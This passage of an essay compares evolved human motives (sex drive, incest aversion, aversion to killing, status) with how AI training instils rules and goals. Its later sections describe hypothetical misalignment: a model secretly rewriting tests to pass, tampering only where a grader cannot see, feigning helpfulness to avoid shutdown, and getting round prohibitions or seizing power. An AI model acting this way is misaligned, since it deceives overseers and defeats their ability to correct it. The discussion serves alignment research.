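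Having less sex would not have produced small families on its own. Suppose unprotected sex at a random time leads to pregnancy 3% of the time. A couple who have sex twice a month would then have about a 52% chance of conceiving within a year (1 − 0.97²⁴). Without contraception or abortion, most such couples would end up with many more than two children.

### The Westermarck effect

In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together as young children become sexually indifferent or averse to each other. Researchers now call this the *Westermarck effect*. Its likely function is to prevent inbreeding. Close relatives often share harmful genes, so a child of two siblings is more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene and be unhealthy.

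In an ordinary family, we can't tell whether a brother and sister avoid sex because they grew up together, because they know they are related, or because everyone around them forbids it. Researchers therefore looked for places where some of these conditions hold without the others.

Children in traditional kibbutzim lived from birth in groups of about 15, ate, slept and showered together, and saw their parents for at most three hours a day, according to *Are moral norms rooted in instincts?* (Cofnas, 2020). The sociologist Joseph Shepher examined nearly 3,000 marriages of people who had grown up in kibbutzim and found only 14 between members of the same group. None of those 14 couples had spent all of their first six years together.

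Someone with seven groupmates of the other sex and 700 other possible partners would marry a groupmate about 1% of the time by chance, or about 30 marriages in 3,000. The actual count of 14 is not dramatically lower, but it is still surprisingly few, because people usually marry those they know well much more often than chance would predict.

The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found better evidence in Taiwan, where some families adopted a baby girl and brought her up with the son she would later marry. In Wolf's records, which covered more than 14,000 women, these marriages produced up to 40% fewer children than ordinary ones and ended in divorce about three times as often. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, report that these differences were clearest when the couple had lived together in the first three years of life.

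A taboo can't explain this, because the parents arranged these marriages and wanted grandchildren from them. Poverty might explain part of it, since adopting a bride cost less than a wedding, but it wouldn't obviously explain why the marriages did worse when the couple had met earlier.

### Which cues the mind uses

Lieberman and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in ordinary families by asking 186 students in California to rank 19 acts by how wrong they were, including sex and marriage between a brother and sister. Among the 112 students with a sibling of the other sex, those who had lived with that sibling longer tended to consider incest more wrong. The correlation was 0.29, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

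Years of living with a sibling of the same sex made no difference (a correlation of 0.01). This counts against a stable or traditional home as the real cause, because the sibling's sex shouldn't matter in that case. Thirteen students had only step- or adoptive siblings of the other sex, and among them the correlation was 0.61, even though they knew they weren't related. But thirteen is a very small sample, and in the full analysis the years of living together explained only about 11% of the differences in how students ranked incest.

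In 2007 Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides made a more specific prediction in *The architecture of human kin detection*. They argue that the mind uses two cues to identify siblings. An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn, which almost guarantees that the baby is a sibling. A younger child can't have seen this with an older sibling, and has to rely on how long they live together. If so, the years spent together should matter for younger siblings but not for older ones who saw their mother with the baby.

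The researchers tested this by asking over 600 people how disgusting they found the thought of sex with a sibling, how wrong they considered incest between other people, and how much they helped their siblings. Among participants who had not seen their mother with the newborn sibling, those who had lived with the sibling longer reported more disgust, more disapproval and more help. Participants who had seen their mother with the newborn reported high levels of disgust and help regardless of how long they had lived with the sibling. Years together also predicted the responses of participants who believed their sibling was adopted or a stepsibling.

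These are correlations, but the pattern is hard to explain any other way. A child who had only learned the rule against incest would have no reason to apply it differently to older and younger siblings.

One of Wolf's results fits less well. Cofnas mentions that Wolf found no sign of sexual dissatisfaction in marriages where the husband was at least nine years older than the bride. Such a husband had probably watched his mother look after his future bride as a baby, which should have made him sexually averse to the girl. But his feelings may not show up in records of births and divorces, and his mother, who had not given birth to the girl, may not have nursed her either.

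### Mistakes in both directions

If the mind relies on these cues, people should make both mistakes that Tooby and Cosmides predicted for the kibbutz. The Taiwanese marriages are good evidence that people can become sexually averse to unrelated companions.

There is less evidence about siblings who grew up apart. Wilson argues in *Incest, Incest Avoidance, and Attachment* that researchers have paid too little attention to incest between relatives separated by adoption. In one German case, a brother and sister who had grown up apart met, became a couple and had four children. The courts convicted the brother, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld the conviction in 2012. So people can lack the aversion even when they know that they are siblings and that incest is illegal. But such cases don't show how common the attraction is, because siblings who meet late and feel no attraction don't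 end up in court.

Wilson also thinks that the inhibition, in parents as well as siblings, comes from a bond formed by feeding, comforting, protecting and playing with a child, rather than from living together alone. An adult who lives with a child but never forms that bond may lack the inhibition. This could help to explain the incest that clinicians see most, the abuse of children by adults in their family. It also means that incest avoidance is far from complete.

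The sociologists Shor and Simchai dispute that people raised together on kibbutzim felt averse to each other sexually. Cofnas writes that a third of the people they interviewed reported strong attraction to at least one member of their childhood group, and another fifth reported moderate attraction. Slightly less than half were indifferent, and hardly anyone felt aversion. Many also remembered a norm against romance within the group, although defenders of Westermarck had said there was none. Shor and Simchai suggest that people in a small, close group they can't leave suppress their attraction because a romance might split the group or end in embarrassment.

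These interviews are good evidence against strong disgust between groupmates, but not against a weaker effect. A person can be attracted to one of seven groupmates and have unusually little interest in the other six. We would need similar interviews with ordinary classmates to know whether the figures are low. In a later survey of people from kibbutzim, Lieberman and the psychologist Thalma Lobel found that the longer two people had lived in the same group, the less attractive they found each other. Suppression for the sake of the group also wouldn't explain the difference between older and younger siblings in the 2007 study. Growing up together probably reduces sexual interest by an amount that varies a lot from person to person.

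### A private aversion and a public taboo

Westermarck thought that the private aversion to incest gave rise to the public taboo. Wolf raised the problem that someone who is disgusted by the thought of sex with her own brother doesn't obviously have a reason to care what other people do with theirs. The philosopher Bernard Williams raised a second problem, that the aversion is toward people one grew up with, while the taboo is about siblings.

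Sesardic, in *From Genes to Incest Taboos*, answers Williams by distinguishing what causes an aversion from what people think it is about. Growing up together may cause the aversion, but people could still experience it as an aversion to siblings, because "sibling" is a more natural category than "someone I spent my early years with". Cofnas replies that the category may seem natural only because we already have rules about siblings. Even if Sesardic is right, his argument does not solve Wolf's problem.

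Lieberman and Lobel's survey suggests that the private aversion doesn't easily turn into moral disapproval. They asked people from kibbutzim to rank ten acts from most to least wrong. As Cofnas points out, people on average ranked sex between groupmates as less wrong than speeding, but put sex between siblings near the most wrong end of the list. Those who had lived in a group for longer ranked sex between groupmates as slightly more wrong, but in another version of the study, time together had no effect on moral judgement.

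Sesardic considers this kind of evidence weaker than it looks. To show that the aversion exists without a taboo, researchers have to study places that have no taboo, and each such place then looks like evidence that the aversion doesn't produce one.

Antfolk, Lieberman and colleagues (2018), in *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs*, propose a reason to care about other people's incest. If my brother and sister have an unhealthy child, my own inclusive fitness suffers. They estimate the cost as

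δ(*r*ₓ + *r*ᵧ),

where δ is the loss of fitness in the child and the other two terms are my relatedness to each parent. They put the loss for a child of siblings at 0.3. If I have a child with my sister, the cost to me is 0.3 × (1 + ½) = 0.45. If my brother does, it is 0.3 × (½ + ½) = 0.3.

In the study, 2,353 people in Finland chose which of two incestuous pairings in their own families they would rather avoid. The formula predicted 84% of the choices, and it did just as well when neither pairing included the person choosing. This could explain why people object to incest in their own family, but not why they object to it among strangers. Someone who had merely learned that incest is worse between closer relatives would also make many of the same choices.

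Cofnas thinks it more likely that societies banned incest because people noticed that it produced unhealthy children. The taboo is also not universal. Many traditional societies had no norm about sex between siblings, and commoners in Roman Egypt seem to have preferred to marry their siblings for at least two and a half centuries.

I think it is safest to count the aversion and the taboo separately. — 

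Parents, priests and courts can renew the incest taboo in each generation, so its survival is weak evidence about motives that natural selection produced. There is better evidence for the aversion itself, which appears in Taiwanese farming families from around 1900 and in Californian students a century later. That is about as close as we can get to comparing earlier and modern conditions.

The aversion to incest has also mostly kept its effect on fitness. Most families still bring up siblings together, so it still mainly keeps apart people whose children would be unhealthy. Among the sibling pairs in the 2003 study, which included half-siblings, stepsiblings and adopted siblings, the correlation between relatedness and years of living together was 0.71.

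### The aversion to killing

People might recoil from violence because they care about the victim or because they find the act itself repellent. Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) distinguish concern for someone who is stabbed from an aversion to stabbing. Only an aversion to the act would be a constraint.

In *Simulating Murder* (2012), Cushman, Gray and colleagues tried to separate the two by removing the harm. Some participants carried out pretend attacks. They hit an assistant's shin with a hammer (he wore a pipe under his trousers), fired a replica gun in his face, drew a rubber knife across his throat, and smacked a lifelike baby doll against a table. A second group watched someone else do these things, and a third made similar movements with no violent meaning, such as hammering an imaginary nail. The experimenter told everyone that the actions were harmless.

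The researchers measured how much the participants' blood vessels tightened, which is a sign of stress. While participants waited, the resistance in their vessels rose by an average of 75 units if they were about to carry out an attack, 34 if they were about to watch one, and 29 if they were about to do something harmless. If people only minded the victim's suffering, carrying out an attack and watching one should have been equally stressful.

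The experiment supports an aversion to the act, but not conclusively. The researchers excluded 33 of the 108 participants from the physiological analysis, mostly because of faulty equipment or implausible readings. People who carried out the attacks also didn't report feeling worse than people who watched. Embarrassment may explain some of the response, since pointing a gun at a stranger's face is embarrassing as well as violent, and hammering an imaginary nail is neither.

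Concern for victims probably matters too. *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy*, a study of patients with dementia, found that people who were less averse to harming others also had less empathic concern.

It is also unclear how much of the aversion came from natural selection. Cushman and colleagues mention a proposal by the psychologist James Blair that children learn it. A child who hits someone sees them cry, which is unpleasant, and after enough repetitions hitting becomes unpleasant too. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* similarly describes learning in which actions that used to turn out badly still feel bad even when a person knows they are now harmless. If this is right, selection may have provided only the distress at crying and a general ability to learn from it. Each person would then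 have to learn the rule against violence, and it would last only as long as children kept having the experiences that teach it.

### Killing at a distance

If the aversion responds to the look and feel of violence, it should be weaker when killing involves neither. Cushman and colleagues suggest that pressing a button to release a bomb, or signing an order for torture, may not trigger it even when the person knows what will follow. The aversion would then fail in the same way as the incest aversion does in siblings who grew up apart, with the mechanism intact but the cue missing.

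They didn't test this, and the usual evidence comes from imaginary cases. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* describes one in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. People are much less willing to approve of pushing the man, although either act kills one person and saves five. But the cases differ in more than distance, because the man's body stops the trolley, whereas the single worker's death is a side effect. People also wouldn't necessarily do what they approve of in a story.

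Cushman and colleagues cite reports that trained soldiers in combat often miss on purpose when they can see the enemy. Those reports rest partly on interviews by S. L. A. Marshall, an American army historian in the Second World War, whose figures later historians have doubted. Bombing and artillery killed enormous numbers of people in the 20th century, so if crews and gunners felt an aversion to killing, it was not enough to stop them.

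### What law and custom contribute

How often people kill depends heavily on the society they live in. Historians estimate that medieval western Europe had 20 or more homicides per 100,000 people a year, whereas the rate today is around one. Chagnon found that more than two fifths of Yanomamö men aged 25 or over had taken part in a killing. In a society without police or courts, a man who failed to avenge his relatives could look like an easy target, and people might honour men who killed.

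Europeans can't have evolved a much stronger aversion to killing in a few hundred years. Courts, police and the decline of feuding are more plausible reasons for the fall in homicide, perhaps along with better medicine, which saves people who would once have died of their wounds. Like the fence round the snake pit, these would reduce homicides whatever people felt about killing. If people learn the aversion, upbringing could also have strengthened it, but nobody measured it in the Middle Ages. So we can't infer from low homicide rates that an inherited rule has lasted.

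We know even less about how the aversion to killing affects fitness. Today, refraining from murder keeps people out of prison, which probably helps them have children. In the past, it may have protected them from revenge, but it may also have made them look weak. Chagnon found that Yanomamö killers had more children, but this doesn't settle whether killing increased fitness, because he counted only living men.

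### The three motives side by side

The three motives differ most clearly in their effects. Sexual desire now leads to far fewer births than it once did, while the aversion to incest still mostly prevents inbreeding. People also have sex less often than they did in 1990, and western Europeans kill each other much less often than they did in the Middle Ages. There is no good evidence that the sex drive or either aversion has itself weakened.

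The evidence about the mechanism is strongest for incest, where researchers have tested specific cues in several populations. It is weaker for sex, because surveys more often record what people do than what they want. For killing, there is too little evidence to say whether the aversion has changed.

| Motive | Mechanism | Act | Effect on fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex drive | Probably persists, on indirect evidence | Persists, but less often than in 1990 | Much weaker: about four times as many acts per birth at a given rate of sex |
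| Aversion to incest | Persists where children grow up together, though its strength varies | Most people still avoid incest, but abuse occurs | Mostly persists; harmful between unrelated groupmates in a kibbutz |
| Aversion to killing | Present today, at least face to face; too little evidence to say whether it has changed | People refrain more than in medieval Europe, probably because of law and custom | Too little evidence to score |

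## Whether any contrast between constraints and outcome-directed drives remains

The claim that the rules survived and fitness did not rests on two different tests. The aversion to incest is counted as surviving because people still feel it, while fitness is counted as lost because people have few children. The first test measures a motive and the second measures an effect of what people do, so comparing the results can't show whether the rules lasted better than fitness did.

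This is the objection in its strongest form. It doesn't require that the sex drive be a motive about acts, or that people never wanted descendants at all. It only asks for the same test on both sides:

1. If we score motives, the incest aversion and the sex drive both seem to have lasted, and nobody has found a drive toward fitness that people once had and then lost.
2. If we score effects, a motive of either kind does well where the relevant part of the environment has stayed the same, and badly where it has changed.

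If we judge by effects, whether constraints seem to last better than drives depends on which part of the environment happened to change. The incest aversion still mostly prevents inbreeding, whereas sex leads to far fewer births than it used to. But if nobody had invented contraception and every country raised its infants in large nurseries, apart from their siblings, sex would produce as many births as ever, while the incest aversion would mostly keep unrelated people apart, as in a kibbutz. Someone in that world could argue from the same human motives that drives last better than constraints.

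A defender can reply that people developed contraception deliberately because they wanted sex without pregnancy, while hardly anyone wanted a way around the incest aversion. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, similarly thinks that human desires diverged from reproduction largely because people can think and plan. This is a good point, because a drive gives people a reason to look for easier ways to satisfy it, and some of those ways will leave out the part that used to matter for fitness.

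But people also look for ways round a constraint when it blocks something they want. Sotala describes what amounts to an example. Foragers often limited their families by infanticide, and farming societies later developed taboos against it. Modern contraception lets people have small families without breaking the taboo, so the taboo lasted but no longer keeps families large. Carlsmith warns that AIs might get round their prohibitions in the same way. The incest aversion has largely avoided this problem because few people want what it forbids. An aversion to something most people wanted would probably have fared worse.

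### Installed motives and the selection criterion

The remaining contrast is between the motives that selection gave people, such as hunger, lust and disgust at incest, and the selection criterion, inclusive fitness. People kept those motives but never adopted inclusive fitness as a goal or any other kind of motive. Rules, such as disgust at incest, and drives, such as hunger and lust, are both among the motives people kept, so this contrast doesn't help an AI designer decide whether to rely on rules or on goals.

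The contrast matters more in a different debate over whether an AI will come to want what its training rewards. Both sides of that debate agree that humans never pursued fitness, but they draw opposite conclusions from this.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky concludes that training an AI hard on an exact target doesn't by itself make the AI pursue that target in new environments. Soares makes a similar argument. Our ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good, and they couldn't yet reason about fitness. When people became able to reason about it, they invented condoms rather than starting to eat and have sex for the sake of their genes. Soares similarly expects AIs' abilities to carry over to new situations better than their good behaviour does.

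Soares shows how little people care about fitness itself by asking whether you would agree to be killed and replaced by something that used your atoms to spread your genes as widely as possible. A true fitness maximizer would consider this close to the best possible offer.

Sotala is more hopeful, arguing that selection favoured particular traits rather than fitness as such, and that human minds have kept those traits. For example, selection favoured people who cared about their children, and most parents still do. On this view, training an AI to care about human values would be similar, so we should expect the AI to go on caring. It might even be more reliable than people, because selection gave people many competing desires and kept changing which traits it favoured.

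Sotala illustrates the last point with bacteria. Some make a toxin that kills their neighbours and an antidote that protects them from it. They spread until every survivor is immune. Making the toxin then wastes energy, so bacteria that stop making it do better. After that, making the antidote wastes energy too. Once no bacteria have it, bacteria that make both have the advantage again. Selection thus favours the toxin at one stage and works against it at another, whereas engineers who train an AI to label pictures reward the right label throughout.

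A commenter on Sotala's essay replies that what training favours can change in the same way. When AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, trains against other versions of itself, a tactic that beats weak early versions stops working once later versions learn to counter it. Sotala answers that AlphaGo's training still rewards winning, whereas the bacteria are more like a program rewarded first for winning and then for losing. The commenter has the stronger case, because on Birch's account the standard for the bacteria, inclusive fitness, also stays constant. The bacteria that spread at each stage are the ones that leave more copies, just as the versions of AlphaGo that do well in training are the ones that win.

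The exchange led Sotala to separate two versions of the argument from evolution. Sotala accepts the weak version, in which the reason a process produced a motive does not constrain that motive afterwards. An AI's behaviour may therefore depart from its designers' intentions by some unknown amount once circumstances change. In the strong version, what humans do now has nothing to do with what selection favoured in them, so we should expect an AI's behaviour to become almost unrecognizable. Sotala rejects this because people still act on the desires they have always had, though in new forms and with different weights.

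The commenter thinks pessimists need only the weak version. Suppose an AI makes people happy only because they would otherwise switch it off, and what it has wanted all along is worthless to them. Disaster would follow if people lost the ability to switch it off, even if the AI's goal never changed.

Sotala replies that new behaviour can still be familiar. A warrior from an ancient tribe might despise office work, but we can understand his love of valour, which survives in sport and games. People who had lost relatives to a disease would have cheered the doctors who wiped it out, even if they didn't understand the methods. Sotala thinks people would generally still be happy with an AI whose behaviour changed only in this way.

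Part of this disagreement again arises because Sotala looks at motives, which have changed little, while the pessimists look at effects, where the gap is enormous. dynomight mentions a Dutch sperm donor who may have 1,000 children, over 600 times as many as an average man in a rich country, and hardly any men want to copy him. dynomight thinks the same facts support two contradictory readings. Perhaps evolution failed, because people happily pursue friends, sex and respect without spreading their genes. Or perhaps it did rather well, because people could have used birth control to stop having babies altogether, but many instead go to great trouble to have them.

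The human record supports the weak version but can't establish the strong one, and it is less reassuring than Sotala suggests. We understand the ancient warrior because we share his motives, but people never shared the motives of the commenter's AI. Human evolution also had no designer who wanted one thing and got another. Soares grants that evolution can't want anything but doesn't find this reassuring, since an AI might equally regard its makers' wishes as too incoherent to count.

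Whoever is right, the dispute is no reason to prefer rules to drives. If training fails to give an AI the goals its makers intended, it could also fail to give it the intended rules.

### Whether distant goals are hard to instil

A defender of the comparison could drop the claim about which motives last and argue instead that optimizing processes perhaps produce rules easily but distant goals rarely. Selection has favoured fitness for as long as there has been life, yet it gave people only a moderate wish for descendants, whereas it did give them a workable aversion to incest.

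Failures of this kind are hard to interpret, as dynomight explains. If people have a goal that helped their ancestors reproduce, we know selection could produce it. If they lack one, it may have been hard to produce or may not have mattered enough. Before contraception, a stronger wish for grandchildren might have added few descendants, so we can infer little from its absence about how hard it would have been to instil.

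Even if the difficulty was real, it may have come from the particular way selection works. Humans had no concept of inclusive fitness, whereas AIs, according to Carlsmith, need to understand words like "honesty" at an early stage of training. (Understanding honesty is not the same as caring about it, as Carlsmith also says.)

Selection also shaped the brain only indirectly. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope points out that evolution acted on the human learning process through the genome. Pope adds that evolution couldn't select against a desire for ice cream before ice cream existed, whereas engineers can penalize an AI for behaviour they don't want.

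Social status is hard to reconcile with these explanations. Eli Tyre argues in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that status is an abstract concept with no fixed appearance. It can come from money, technical skill or success in war, and people seek it on internet forums without seeing each other's faces. Tyre contrasts this with men's sexual tastes, which respond to visible features such as unwrinkled skin. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile doesn't find her less attractive. Yet many people pursue status through careers that take decades and that no forager could have imagined. If selection could make people want something so abstract, the fact that it shapes the brain only indirectly can't fully explain why people don't want descendants more.

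Tyre leaves open whether people have a status drive because it was more useful than a drive toward fitness, or because it was easier to encode. Only the second explanation would support the idea that distant goals are hard to instil.

In a comment on Tyre's essay, Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain with AI safety in mind, suggests how such a drive might work. People find it rewarding when someone else, especially a friend or an idol, feels good about them. The reward has to start with meetings in person, and then it spreads to similar situations, such as praise online. In his example, a boy wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and dreams of being a film star at dinner, and he may not realize that these wishes have anything in common. Byrnes thinks this mechanism works for certain social goals but couldn't work for inclusive fitness.

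If Byrnes is right, the important difference between status and descendants may be how soon people find out how they are doing. They can often tell within seconds whether someone admires them, but they have to wait decades for grandchildren. So selection may have trouble instilling distant goals. But that is a difference between near and distant outcomes, and it doesn't show that rules are easier to instil than drives, since status is an outcome too and selection seems to have instilled a drive for it.

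### The outcomes people do pursue

A fair comparison would set the rules against outcome-directed drives that people have. dynomight tried half of this, using a list of human goals that the psychologist Douglas Kenrick and colleagues published in 2010. They based the list on how goals relate to reproduction. dynomight scored each goal from 0, if modern people completely disregard it, to 10, if they pursue it as strongly as their ancestors did.

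| Goal | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Food, warmth and other bodily needs | 9.5 | People still avoid starving and freezing, but many eat badly |
| Safety | 9 | People still avoid drowning and fights, but could do more about traffic accidents |
| Friends and family | 6 | Most adults could have more friends with moderate effort, and television is a substitute |
| Status | 10 | Interest seems undiminished, and may even have grown |
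| Finding a mate | 8 | There are substitutes and many competing activities |
| Keeping a mate | 8 | Divorce has declined since the 1980s, but a comparison with tribal bands is difficult |
| Raising children | 7 | Birth rates have fallen, but people go through a lot to become parents |

The average is 8.2. These numbers are guesses, as dynomight admits, and the list contains no rules about incest or killing, so we can't use it to tell whether drives have lasted as well as rules. But the guesses would have to be very different to suggest that outcome-directed drives generally fade.

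The score for raising children is the most open to dispute, because birth rates have fallen so far. Sotala cites a 2022 study in which 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any, so the other 78% either had children or wanted them. Sotala also argues that parents have always weighed children against other things. The Ache killed about a fifth of their children, and in one study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Another commenter objects that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother still has to endure a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. That is true, and it helps explain why contraception had such a large effect. But it means that contraception made an old preference easier to act on, which is compatible with parents caring about their children as much as ever.

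People are also surprisingly unwilling to accept substitutes for children. Many people dote on their pets, but few parents would give up a child for one. A reader of dynomight's essay remarks that most people would gladly eat calorie-free sweets but would be horrified by a pill that gave them the feelings of parenthood without a child. Some birds, by contrast, neglect their own eggs to look after enormous fake ones.

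Status has the highest score, but it is also the easiest drive to misjudge. Tyre worries about defining it after the fact, by calling something "status" because modern people turned out to pursue it. dynomight observes that the same method would let us say humans are beautifully adapted to watching short videos on their phones. A commenter on Tyre's essay learned that grooming is a sign of status among some primates and felt no urge to be groomed. Another points out that nobody has defined status well enough to check whether people's motives are aimed at it. People clearly still plan for years to win other people's respect, but it is much less clear whether they want exactly what their ancestors wanted.

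The status drive may also depend on cues, as the incest aversion does. In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that much of the modern lifestyle results from the particular way people evolved to detect relative status. He compares this with creatures that recognize water by its smell and would drink something that smelled like water even if it didn't feel like water.

People also still try hard to stay alive, but this is weak evidence that a specific drive to survive has lasted, because almost any other goal gives them a reason to. A mother who wants to see her children grow up has to survive, whether or not she is afraid of death.

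Together, these drives have produced far more new behaviour than the rules have. People who want children now freeze their eggs, have doctors fertilize them in a laboratory and choose among the embryos. People who want respect write software or collect followers. Refraining from incest, by contrast, requires no particular action, just as it required none ten thousand years ago.

This contrast between rules and drives is real, and it would matter to anyone predicting what a cleverer agent will do. But it concerns how much behaviour changes while a motive stays the same, and it doesn't show that rules last longer. Human evolution is hardly needed as evidence for it, since an outcome-directed drive by definition leaves the means open.

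### Breeding for tameness

Natural selection favoured whatever behaviour led to surviving offspring, whereas a breeder can choose animals for the behaviour itself, which sounds much more like instilling a rule. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for training an AI and prefers animal breeding. He thinks that humans actively bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction would quite likely be friendly and correctable, at least across the range of behaviour that humans show today.

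The best-known experiment of this kind began in 1959, when the geneticist Dmitri Belyaev started breeding silver foxes in Siberia. Belyaev wanted to know what would happen if he selected strictly for tameness (Dugatkin, 2018). At first the researchers tested about 100 foxes a year and bred about a dozen that were slightly calmer than most, according to Science News' *Fox experiment is replaying domestication in fast-forward*. Most of the original foxes reacted to human contact with fear, aggression or both. *Human Social Evolution* reports that the team selected about the tamest 10% of each generation, and that after several generations the foxes engaged with people willingly.

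The team also bred the most aggressive foxes with one another. Simpson (2020) writes in *Fear and Foxes* that the two lines behave very differently more than 50 generations later. To find out whether upbringing was responsible, the researchers gave cubs from tame mothers to aggressive foster mothers, and vice versa. The cubs behaved like their genetic parents. Tame foxes also have lower blood levels of a hormone that triggers the body's stress response.

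So direct selection on behaviour works, and the results are heritable. This supports Sotala's view that animals keep the traits selection actually favoured. The speed is less impressive because breeders had already kept these foxes in captivity for about 50 years. *Being a Dog* makes the stronger claim that the original stock came from more than 50 generations of selection for docility.

The foxes probably didn't acquire a rule, though. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* lists several meanings researchers have given to tameness, including less fear, less aggression and weaker reactions to stress. A fox that isn't afraid of people has no urge to bite them, so it has nothing to hold back. A constraint has to stop an animal from doing something it otherwise has a reason to do. Researchers could test for one by giving a hungry tame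 fox a good reason to bite, for instance by taking away its food. The tame foxes' eagerness for human company looks more like a drive toward an outcome.

Breeding for tameness also leaves many other motives unchanged. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes an experiment on red junglefowl, the wild ancestors of chickens. Birds selected for reduced fear of humans were calmer and explored less, but they were as keen as ever to perch and bathe in dust. Domestication typically changes how easily something triggers a behaviour, not the basic behaviour of the species. A breeder who selects for good conduct toward people may well get it without changing the motives that the selection test didn't measure.

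The fox experiment also doesn't show whether rules outlast drives. The researchers selected one line for tameness and the other for aggression, but neither for achieving a result by any available means. They also kept selecting in every generation, so we don't know how well tameness would last without selection. In a proper test, researchers would breed one line of animals to leave a certain food alone and another to get it however they could. They would then stop selecting, move both lines somewhere unfamiliar and see which trait held up better.

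The way dogs live has at least changed more. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* notes that many modern breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and that most exceptions are breeds that people selected for aggression. But people have kept breeding and training dogs throughout, so dogs are poor evidence about what lasts when selection stops.

The essay also imagines dogs that become far more intelligent than humans but keep a dog's psychology. They might replace us with owners who loved them and played with them more than any human could. Christiano is more optimistic. He thinks the breeding programme would plausibly break down only far beyond present human abilities if the smartest of the friendly humans kept running it carefully. No breeding experiment provides evidence about either forecast, because none has produced an animal clever enough to find radically new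 ways of getting what it wants.

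## What the human case can say about AI training

Training a language model is more like breeding foxes than natural selection, because people decide what to reward. Developers first train the model to predict text, most of it written by humans. They then usually apply *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts many tasks, a *grader* (a program or another model) scores each attempt, and an update makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

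Part of the resemblance to evolution is exact. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, treat a model's possible answers as a population whose members become more or less common with each update. A trait is any property of an answer that can be scored, such as agreeing with the user. If *s* is an answer's score for the trait, and *ω* is the answer's new probability divided by its old one, the average level of the trait changes by

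Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*].

This is the Price equation, which biologists have used since 1970 to describe how the average value of a trait changes between generations. The covariance is positive if answers with more of the trait became more likely. The other term covers changes in the scores themselves. It is zero for a trait like agreement, because a given answer agrees with the user just as much whichever version of the model wrote it.

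Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and an update multiplies the probability of those answers by 1.1 and of the rest by 0.9. The covariance between agreement and the multiplier is 0.5 × 1.1 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so agreement rises from 50% to 55%. This can happen even if the grader didn't reward agreement itself, as long as the answers that agreed tended to have something else the grader rewarded.

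Soubki and colleagues tested this by training a small model on multiple-choice arithmetic in several separate runs, with a hint from the user in each question. The grader rewarded only correct answers. The hints were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The researchers then gave the resulting models questions with wrong hints. Models whose training hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong one. With four options, a guess is right a quarter of the time, so a hint that was right half the time had been a useful cue. The models kept following it when it no longer led to correct answers, much as people raised together in a kibbutz lose sexual interest in companions who aren't their siblings.

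The terms used for human evolution therefore have reasonable counterparts in AI training, though each match fails somewhere:

| Human evolution | AI training | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Selection criterion: inclusive fitness | Reward | Developers choose the reward and can change it |
| Adaptation, such as the sex drive | Learned motive, such as following hints | Selection changed genomes, which then built brains; training changes the model directly |
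| Ancestral environment | Training tasks | Developers can add tasks that resemble the conditions they expect |
| Modern environment | Deployment, when people use the model | Developers can test the model first, and retrain or withdraw it later |
| Effect on fitness | The reward the behaviour would have earned | Developers also care whether the behaviour is what they intended |

### Rewarding acts, and concepts that come first

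A grader in AI training can reward restraint directly, whereas natural selection favours restraint only when it leads to more copies of a gene. In a discussion under *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting*, one person argues that reinforcement learning rewards outcomes and so strengthens whatever reasoning is good at achieving them. Another replies that people usually design rewards this way, but that a grader could judge the means as well as the result.

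A grader that gives one point when a program passes its tests will also give a point to a model that secretly rewrites the tests. If the grader also takes off two points for tampering, cheating scores −1, honest failure scores 0 and honest success scores 1. But the penalty works only when the grader notices the tampering. A model trained this way might learn not to tamper at all, or only to avoid tampering where a grader could see it.

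The order in which a model learns things also differs from the human case. A language model learns the concept of honesty from human text before anyone rewards it for being honest, which should make a rule against lying easier to instil. But it also learns the concepts of profit, victory and reward from that text, so drives toward outcomes should be easier to instil too, and rules gain no particular advantage.

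A model may even benefit from acquiring its own selection criterion as a goal. Symons could say that fitness maximization existed nowhere, either in the design or in a designer. A grader does exist, often as a file of code, and a model can read about graders in general and sometimes find the one scoring it. The grader also returns a score soon after the attempt, so the model doesn't face the problem Cosmides and Tooby described, of having to wait two generations to learn whether it chose well.

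### Relying on motives to reject certain acts

Carlsmith's 2025 essay on safe AI motivations is a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect current methods to produce AIs with strange, inhuman drives. Carlsmith thinks they may be right about the drives, but he thinks such drives are most dangerous in an AI that pursues a long-term aim as hard as it can, because even a small error in the aim could then ruin the result. He would rather have AIs that follow instructions and turn down opportunities to seize power.

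Carlsmith divides an AI's incentives into four parts: ambition (how much it wants power), satisfaction (how content it is without power), inhibition (how much it minds the acts needed to get power), and failure aversion (how much it minds failing). Inhibition comes from motives about acts. An AI with a motive to obey would reject any option that didn't follow its instructions, even if obeying now meant it would be switched off and could never obey again.

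Carlsmith suspects that such motives can be slightly wrong without disaster. In his analogy, a program can label an unfamiliar photograph correctly with a fairly rough concept of a cat, but it needs a much better one to produce the most catlike image possible. A constraint is more like labelling, because the AI only has to recognize forbidden options and drop them. Carlsmith imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. That AI may still refuse every lie that would help it take power. He admits that this is an intuition, and that nobody has worked out rigorously how fragile such motives are.

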